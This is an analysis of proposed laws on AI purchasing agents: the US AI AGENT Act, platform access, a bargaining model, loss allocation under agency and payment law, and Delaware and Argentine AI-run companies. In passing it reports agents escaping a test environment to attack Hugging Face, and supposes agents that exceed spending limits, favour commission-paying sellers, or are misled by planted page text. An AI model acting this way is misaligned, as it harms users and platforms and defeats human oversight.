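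Platforms could also charge agents that make too many requests, as long as the fee is proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of serving them. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. Even slower agents can be expensive to serve in large numbers. A million agents each checking one price every minute for five days would send the platform 7.2 billion requests.

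### A duty of loyalty

The U.S. Senate draft also addresses loyalty, which the four proposals mostly do not cover. Under the draft, an agent must not act in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes reasonably foreseeable harm to the user, or is "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". It must also act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person.

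This test is stricter than a signed mandate, which would let the agent pay $5,900 for chairs for the sake of a commission when equally good ones cost $4,800. Such an order would surely not meet a buyer's reasonable expectations.

The wording forbids acts that benefit the agent, but commissions go to the provider. The rule on reasonable expectations may close this gap. Commissions would remain legal. Warner's section-by-section summary allows affiliate links, which pay a fee for each sale, if the agent does not put its own interests ahead of the consumer's. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push providers from advertising towards subscriptions or flat fees.

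No contract or consent could waive these duties. That protects people who click "agree" without reading, but it also stops an informed customer from accepting a free agent that favours certain sellers. The duties would also apply to agents that platforms supply. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) gives the example of a customer shopping on Amazon with Alexa, who would be entitled to an assistant that served the customer's interests and not Amazon's.

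The FTC would enforce the duties and count each affected user as a separate violation, so one biased update to a popular agent could produce 100,000 violations. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue. It also does not specify who bears the loss from a bad purchase.

### How the bill compares with the four proposals

| Proposal | What the June draft requires | What it leaves out |
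|---|---|---|
| Registered objectives | Providers register with the FTC | Any statement of what an agent or task is for |
| Audit logs | Agents keep real-time records of their actions and show them to the user on request | Required fields, a retention period and protection against tampering |
| Expiring authority | Users can revoke a delegation, with prompt notice to the platform | Any fixed expiry |
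| Shared standards | NIST identifies open protocols or writes model standards | A duty on platforms to adopt them |

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, says the bill creates a registry for "trusted AI agents". But the draft requires the provider to register, not each agent or task. A platform could look up the company behind the chair agent, but not find out that the agent was supposed to buy chairs.

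The record-keeping duty mainly serves the user. The user can tell the agent to delete its records, which protects privacy but could also destroy evidence that a seller needs. A buyer who regretted an order could have the records deleted before disputing it, unless the FTC's detailed rules prevented this.

The U.S. Senate draft does not make a delegation lapse after a set time, and Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill mentions only revocation. An agent that a user authorised once and then forgot could keep its access for years. The FTC or NIST could still add expiry dates, because the draft lets the FTC set special terms for particular kinds of commerce and gives NIST the task of setting standards for limited, revocable credentials. NIST's tasks also include communicating revocations in real time.

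The rule on delegation is stricter. An agent may pass its authority to another company's system only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the second agent takes on the same duties. The office manager would therefore have to agree before the chair agent handed the payment to another company's agent. The rule is less clear about several agents from one provider, which could still duplicate an order.

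NIST would also have to cover how to verify an agent's identity and registration, and how to create auditable records. It would have 180 days to identify suitable protocols, but platforms would have only 120 days to document their interfaces. Platforms could therefore build 20 different interfaces before NIST had recommended any protocols.

### The arguments over forced access

The case for access rests on competition. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) says access would let start-ups compete with the biggest technology companies on equal terms. Otherwise, a platform with its own shopping agent can exclude a better one, and customers must use the platform's agent or shop for themselves. The Ninth Circuit was sympathetic, saying that the ban on Perplexity "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)). The Electronic Frontier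 Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported Perplexity on appeal, as did the browser maker Mozilla.

Platforms also have a reasonable case for refusing outside agents. Zhang and Xu (2026) explain in *Delegation Rights* that automated access can overload a site, make fraud harder to detect and expose other people's data. A bank might normally block the payment when a customer logs in at 3 a.m. and empties an account, but that pattern could be ordinary for an agent. Every interface for outside agents also gives attackers another way in.

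A platform's business model is harder to defend as a reason to refuse other firms' agents. An agent that compares offers and ignores advertisements could reduce the revenue that helps a marketplace pay for search, reviews and customer service. But that revenue comes partly from steering shoppers towards products they would not otherwise choose, and it may fall simply because the agent is doing its job. A platform can, however, cite security when it really wants to protect its advertising, because the same technical restriction serves both purposes.

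Warner cited the July attack on Hugging Face when introducing the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents carried out the attack after escaping a test environment. The attack shows why platforms need the power to shut agents out quickly, but it is weak evidence for registration, because those agents were not acting for any consumer and would not have sought the FTC's permission.

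### Who should decide? An economic model

Zhang and Xu analyse the choice by modelling a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each first invests in making automated access work, for example by adapting an agent to one marketplace, and then they bargain over the gains. Because they cannot write a complete contract beforehand, whoever controls access has more bargaining power once the others have invested. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

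The model divides the gains among the three parties by Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds when it joins, taken across all six possible joining orders. Suppose automated shopping on a marketplace is worth $120 in total, and the provider must first spend $45 adapting its agent. If the platform can veto access, no two parties can create any value without the third, so each gets $40. Since the provider would lose $5, it doesn't invest.

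Now suppose the law gives users the right to send agents, and the user and provider can create $90 of value without the platform's cooperation. The provider adds $90 in one of the six orders, $120 in two and nothing in three. Its share is (90 + 120 + 120) ÷ 6 = $55, which makes the investment worthwhile. The user also gets $55, and the platform gets $10.

But the agent may harm people outside the bargain. For example, it might cause $30 of harm to other customers unless the provider spends $5 on safety. If the provider does not have to pay for the harm, it has no reason to spend the $5. Zhang and Xu's third option, certified delegation, protects an agent's access only if the agent meets a verifiable standard, which here would include the safety work.

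| Who controls access | What the provider does | Total gain after costs and harm |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | Does not invest | $0 |
| The user | Invests $45 but skips the safety work | $120 − $45 − $30 = $45 |
| The user, if the agent is certified | Invests $45 and spends $5 on safety | $120 − $45 − $5 = $70 |

Other numbers can reverse the ranking. If certification cost $15 instead of $5, the provider would lose money and stay away, and the total gain would fall to zero. If the harm were $100 and nobody could prevent it, a platform veto would beat a right for users. Zhang and Xu likewise find that the best arrangement depends on the setting, and that platform control is more attractive where privacy or harm to third parties matters most. They describe their simulations as illustrations, not estimates of any real dispute. The model supports the general shape of Warner's bill, but it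 also gives a reason to make certification cheap, and it offers less support for letting providers register on their own word.

### Can anyone verify that an agent is loyal?

Certified delegation needs a verifiable standard. Goodman, a law professor, argues that the technology for governing agents as Warner's draft specifies does not exist yet. Governing them that way would require reliable records of what an agent did and why, a dependable way to withdraw consent, and security controls better than today's best. When several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the agent responsible.

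The objection is strongest when it concerns why an agent acted. The draft asks only for records of actions, which ordinary software can write. But whether an agent was loyal often depends on its reasons, and its written reasoning is an unreliable guide to them. If the agent paid $5,900 for faster delivery, it may have wrongly guessed that the office manager was in a hurry. Goodman notes that such a mistake could be hard to distinguish from an agent favouring its own side.

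A regulator could learn more from many purchases than from one. Suppose the FTC examined 1,000 orders in which a seller that paid commission charged more than an equally good rival. If the agent chose the commission-paying seller in 700 of them, its guesses about delivery would be unlikely to explain the pattern. No single user could find this pattern in their own records, so detecting it depends largely on the FTC using its investigative powers.

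The draft is premature, but Goodman does not think this is a fatal flaw, because government can push auditing methods forward. A greater worry may be that the regulator could use its power to register and deregister agents to reward or punish particular companies, since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss commissioners of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

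### What happened in Europe

The EU's Digital Markets Act is the closest precedent for Warner's access duties. It applies to large "gatekeeper" platforms, and it presumes that a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU is one. Gatekeepers must make certain services work with those of other companies. Goodman observes that this requirement has been difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple.

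Meta had to start opening WhatsApp to other messaging services in March 2024, but it announced the first two outside apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, only in November 2025. In March 2025 the European Commission told Apple in detail how to open nine iPhone features to other companies' devices, such as headphones and watches. Apple challenged the decision in court.

Both cases involved fairly stable functions, such as sending a message or pairing headphones. A shopping site changes much more often, and any redesign of its checkout might break an outside agent. Warner's draft forbids changes that unreasonably undermine access and requires advance notice of other changes. The FTC would still have to decide for each redesign whether the platform was improving its shop or shutting out a competitor.

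Industry opposition could stop the bill before any of this arises. Earlier versions of a broader bill against discrimination by large platforms died amid strong opposition from technology companies, and Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar revived that bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

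## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority?

No single law in the United States or Europe determines who bears the loss. It depends on contract law, payment law, the firm's payment method and the provider's terms. The AI AGENT Act would not settle the question either. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that produces a much more expensive booking than the user expected, and notes that the bill also leaves open when an agent legally binds its user.

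Three versions of the chair purchase show how the rules differ:

- Misreading: the agent decides that the $6,000 limit excludes delivery and tax, and pays seller A $6,600 with the firm's card.
- False claim: seller A's product page falsely states that seller B has recalled its chairs. The agent pays seller A $5,900, although seller B's equally good chairs cost $4,800.
- Theft: someone copies the agent's payment credential and has $5,900 worth of chairs delivered to a warehouse the firm has never heard of.

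### Does the order bind the firm?

Under US agency law, a human buyer has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has told them. A buyer who reasonably thought the $6,000 limit excluded tax could therefore have had authority to pay $6,600. But Monday's instruction said "in total", so a court might well find that reading unreasonable.

The firm may have to pay anyway if the buyer had apparent authority, because a spending limit that the seller never saw usually doesn't protect the firm. Hiding the $6,000 ceiling helps the firm bargain, but the firm cannot then argue that the seller should have known about it.

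Courts could apply these rules to software only by analogy. The Restatement's definition of agency, which Kolt quotes, requires the agent to consent to act for the principal, and a program cannot consent in the legal sense. A human agent who exceeds their authority and fails to bind the principal generally has to compensate the seller, but when the agent is software, the seller has no such person to sue.

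Electronic-transactions law partly settles who bears the loss. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, lets two programs form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Neither law specifies what happens when a program exceeds its instructions. However, UETA's official comments treat the program as a tool and its user as generally responsible for the results, which suggests that the firm using the agent would bear the loss.

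UETA also lets people cancel some mistaken orders. An individual who mistypes a quantity on a seller's automated site can cancel if the site gave no chance to correct the error and the person reports it promptly and returns the goods unused. But the rule covers only errors the individual made, so it doesn't apply when the agent made the error.

Another UETA rule is more useful to the firm. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can cancel an erroneous order if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure. Suppose the firm and seller A agree that every order must carry a signed statement that the total is within the firm's limit. If the firm's gateway withholds the statement and seller A ships the chairs anyway, the firm has a good case for cancelling.

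A firm whose AI agent places a mistaken order may have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps most when the seller had reason to know of the error. A seller might have reason to know, for example, if a firm that always buys 40 chairs orders 400. But if software accepted the order, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew. It held that a platform had broken its contract by cancelling automated trades made at about 250 times the market price.

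### What each party would owe

| | Misreading, $6,600 | False claim, $5,900 | Theft, $5,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Probably the full price | The price, unless it cancels because of the false claim | Little or nothing on a credit card, possibly everything on a bank transfer |
| Provider | Whatever its contract promises | The same, and perhaps more if it was careless | Damages if its own carelessness exposed the credential, subject to its contract |
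| Seller | Nothing, if it had no reason to suspect an error | A refund or damages | Often bears the loss on an online card sale |
| Payment company | Usually nothing, unless it had agreed to enforce the limit | Usually nothing | A refund, which it may recover from the seller |

The firm's claim against the provider may be worth very little. Software contracts commonly cap damages at the fees paid over the previous year, which would be $240 on a $20-a-month plan. A large firm could negotiate a higher cap, or a promise to reimburse it for any order outside a signed limit.

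Seller A is the obvious party to pay for the false claim. A buyer can normally cancel a contract that the seller obtained through an important false statement, or claim damages. A court would have to accept that the buying firm relied on the statement even though only its software read it, but that seems a small step if the same software can make a contract for the firm. Seller B may also have a claim for false advertising, since it lost a sale. The case against seller A is weaker if a stranger planted the text in a product review and seller A didn't know.

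### Theft and the payment rules

The payment method can matter more than anything the agent did.

| How the thief paid | What the account holder can lose | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | At most $50 | A firm with ten or more employee cards from one issuer may have agreed to bear more |
| US consumer's bank account | $50 if they report the theft within two business days of learning of it, or up to $500 if they report later | No cap on later transfers that they could have prevented by reporting within 60 days of the bank statement |
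| US firm's bank transfer | Possibly everything, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure | The firm proves that the thief did not get in through its own people or systems |
| EU card or account | At most €50 | The customer bears everything after fraud or gross negligence, and businesses may have agreed to other terms |

The rule on US business transfers is the harshest for a firm with a purchasing agent. If a thief took the key from the firm's server, the firm would probably bear the loss. If the thief took it from the provider, the firm and its bank might argue over whether the firm controlled the source of the leak.

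After the bank that issued a card refunds a payment, the card network's rules determine whether the bank can recover the money from the seller. Sellers generally bear the loss from fraud in online sales, but the bank usually bears it if it verified the cardholder, for example with a code sent to a phone. Each network decides whether a signed mandate gives a seller the same protection.

### Authorised to spend, but not on this

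Payment law mostly divides transactions into authorised and unauthorised. An agent's purchase can be both, because the office manager gave the agent access to the card but never agreed to pay $6,600. PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026) reports that Troy Mann of the payments technology company FIS expects the next disputes to be about who gave the agent permission to spend and whether the bank can prove it.

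US rules for consumers' bank accounts cover a closely similar case between people. Suppose a consumer lends a friend a debit card and PIN to withdraw $100, and the friend takes $300. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, the consumer is liable for the whole $300 unless they had already told the bank that the friend no longer had permission. If the same rule applied to agents, users would bear the loss when an agent misread their instructions.

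The rule may not apply, because it concerns transfers by another person and software is not a person. But the user may be no better off if it doesn't. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit treated the user, not the provider, as the one who accessed Amazon. If courts extended that reasoning from hacking to payments, they would treat the user as having made the $6,600 payment.

EU law gives the customer stronger grounds to dispute a payment. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the agreed form, and the bank has to prove this. A record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. If the agreed form was a signed mandate with a $6,000 limit, a wallet provider that released $6,600 would struggle to prove consent.

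EU customers also have eight weeks to request a refund of an authorised payment that the seller initiated, if the authorisation did not state an exact amount and the payment was more than they could reasonably have expected. An open mandate seems to meet the first condition because it states only a ceiling, but the agent later signs a closed mandate for an exact amount. If that signature counts as the customer's authorisation, the customer loses the right to a refund.

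Card-network dispute rules have a similar gap. Visa sorts disputes into fraud, authorisation, processing errors and consumer disputes. The misreading doesn't clearly fit any of these, since nobody stole the card and the goods and price match the order. Even the false claim may not qualify as "not as described", because seller A lied about seller B's chairs but described its own accurately.

### Making the provider pay

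Strict liability would require the provider to compensate the firm even if the provider had taken reasonable care. This rule makes most sense for losses from the false claim when seller A has vanished, because the provider can choose a model that resists manipulation and the firm usually can't. If one order in 500 went wrong at a cost of $1,100, the provider would need to add $2.20 to the price of each order.

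But a firm that knew the provider would pay might stop setting careful limits. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making the firm bear the first part of any loss, or by making the provider pay only for orders that broke a written limit. The second option would exclude the false claim, because a $5,900 order is within the limit.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will impose strict liability for defective software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. A firm that overpaid for chairs because its agent exceeded its authority could not use the directive to recover the money.

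Compulsory insurance would help when the responsible party has no money, but it works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 firms each have an agent place a $6,000 order in the same week, and one order in 1,000 is a total loss. The insurer would expect ten claims, or $60,000, and could cover them by charging $6 an order plus its costs. But many agents run on the same model, so their mistakes can coincide. If one misleading page fooled 5% of the 10,000 agents that week, there would be 500 claims, or $3 million. Insurers would need caps on payouts, large reserves or limits on how many customers could use one model.

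The company that issues a surety bond, like the one in Werbach's top tier of registration, normally recovers what it pays out from the business that bought the bond, so the business still has a reason to be careful. But the amount a bond covers is limited too. If ten sellers were each owed $5,900 and the bond was for $10,000, an equal split would give them $1,000 each.

### Delaware's company with an AI manager

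Another approach is to make the agent's business a legal person that a seller can sue. Delaware's Secretary of State and the chief executive of Norm Ai, a legal AI company, argued in Fortune for a new entity called an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* quotes their central argument that a legal identity creates "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. Norm Ai has a commercial interest in the idea because it leads the partnership developing the scheme and sells AI systems for legal compliance.

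The June 2026 draft of the Delaware General Assembly's bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would let an AI agent manage the company on behalf of a single owner, called the member. It would resolve two of the uncertainties above by making the manager legally an agent of the company, even though it is software, and by presuming that it intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. The company would therefore have difficulty arguing that its software did not intend to order the chairs.

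The draft requires a public statement of purpose with a "reasonably detailed" description of the business, which is stricter than Delaware's rule for ordinary companies. The member loses limited liability if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the statement. Outsiders also bear some risk, because the law would deem them to know what the filing contains. A seller that took an order for cryptocurrency mining equipment from an AIC formed to buy office furniture could not easily claim to have been misled.

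To keep its protection, the member must also ensure that the AIC's assets exceed its debts plus a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State would set. The AIC must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. Suppose the minimum is $10,000, the AIC has $20,000 in cash, and its agent's mistakes leave it owing sellers $60,000. The AIC would need assets of more than $70,000, so the member would have to add just over $50,000. Creditors could enforce this duty themselves.

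Read literally, that duty nearly cancels the limited liability that another clause grants, and a court would have to reconcile the two. The top-up also depends on the member having enough money to pay it. Participants in the trial programme must be Delaware entities, not individuals, so the member could be a limited liability company. That company would have to prove it was adequately capitalised when it applied, but it might have much less money a year later.

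AICs could operate only within this programme, which would last 30 months and exclude banking. They could deal only with businesses and other organisations, and would have to disclose their registration number, their liability protection and the date the test ends. Any transaction dispute would have to go to Delaware's Court of Chancery. For a furniture seller in Oregon, hiring a lawyer in Delaware could easily cost more than a $5,900 order. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported in June that legislators would probably introduce the bill in 2027.

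### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for a broader company law on 29 May 2026, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. A draft from that month, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), would let any type of company operate through AI agents and without employees, as long as its name includes "Automatizada". The company would be liable with its own assets for harm its agents cause.

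The article on automated companies sets no minimum capital and requires no insurance. Owners generally risk only what they agreed to contribute. A company that states no purpose may do anything lawful. A seller could find the company's name in its public file, but no financial information to show whether it could pay. If the owners used the company to break the law or defeat other people's rights, courts could reach the owners' assets even without proof of fraudulent intent, but the draft requires courts to apply this exception narrowly.

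The bill also creates a blockchain-based type of company. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that such a company needs a human representative and a human promoter, who has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The promoter's liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered, so it would not cover chairs an agent bought a year later.

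In June, senators heard objections about liability, state oversight and money laundering (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). A Senate committee took up the bill again in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*), where specialists disagreed about it (La Prensa, 2026, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*). Members of the lower house have proposed alternatives, including the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* (Cámara de Diputados), which would combine automated companies with human responsibility.

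### A clear target or an empty shell?

In Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), President Javier Milei defends the bill against the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that removing an accountable human would leave a gap in liability. Milei argues that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, it becomes more important to identify assets that victims can claim, and that a company with a net worth is better than no protection.

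Milei's argument works for an agent with no identifiable owner, but in the chair purchase the seller can already pursue the firm and everything it owns. If the firm moved its purchasing into an automated company with $10,000, the seller would still know whom to pursue, but that company would have much less money to pay a claim. Hadfield and colleagues warn that people could evade liability by shifting it to an agent, and note that existing law can hold people and companies accountable without giving AI legal personhood.

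Owners who operate an agent through a shell company with few assets also have less incentive to prevent harm. Suppose $500 of testing would eliminate a 1% risk that the agent causes $100,000 of damage. The testing is worth doing because the expected damage is $1,000. But if the owner can lose only the company's $10,000, the owner's expected loss is $100, and skipping the testing saves money. Testing would save the owner money only if the company had more than $50,000 at stake.

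Sellers can partly protect themselves by demanding payment in advance from a company with "AIC" or "Automatizada" in its name, but a small shop whose website crashes under an agent's requests has no such protection. Capital and insurance requirements matter most for such victims, and Delaware's draft has much stronger capital requirements than Argentina's. Delaware's most useful ideas, the rules on agency and intent, do not require a new kind of company. A legislature could apply them to any firm that uses an agent and leave the firm's own assets available to claimants.

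### What evidence would the four proposals supply?

| | Misreading | False claim | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered objective | The limit, if the filing says whether it includes tax | The promise to choose on price and quality, but not whether the claim was true | Who the real principal is, but not who placed the order |
| Audit log | The instruction and the $6,600 order | The page the agent read and seller B's quote, but not reliably why it chose seller A | Possibly nothing, since the thief may not have used the firm's software |
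| Expiring authority | Nothing, if the order was in time | Nothing, if the order was in time | Whether the credential had expired or the firm had revoked it |
| Shared standards | The signed limit, and whether the wallet enforced it | The signed price and goods, but not the product page | Which key signed the order, but not who used it |

An agent that misreads its spending limit leaves the best evidence. A signed limit that clearly included tax would show that the agent exceeded its authority, and might also move the loss from the firm to the provider of a wallet that should have refused the payment. But it would not automatically let the firm cancel its contract with an honest seller.

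To prove that seller A made the false claim, the firm needs a copy of the product page as the agent saw it, because seller A can delete the claim afterwards. A hash alone would not be enough, since nobody could recover the words from it. Delaware's draft would require an AIC's manager to keep a signed record of every action, but a record containing only "ordered 40 chairs" would not preserve the page.

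In the theft case, the fact that the firm's log contains no such order helps the firm only if it can show that the log is complete. The time when the firm revoked the credential could be decisive if the seller or bank accepted it afterwards. If the thief acted before anyone noticed, the best evidence may be the seller's delivery record, which shows that the chairs went to a warehouse with no connection to the firm.
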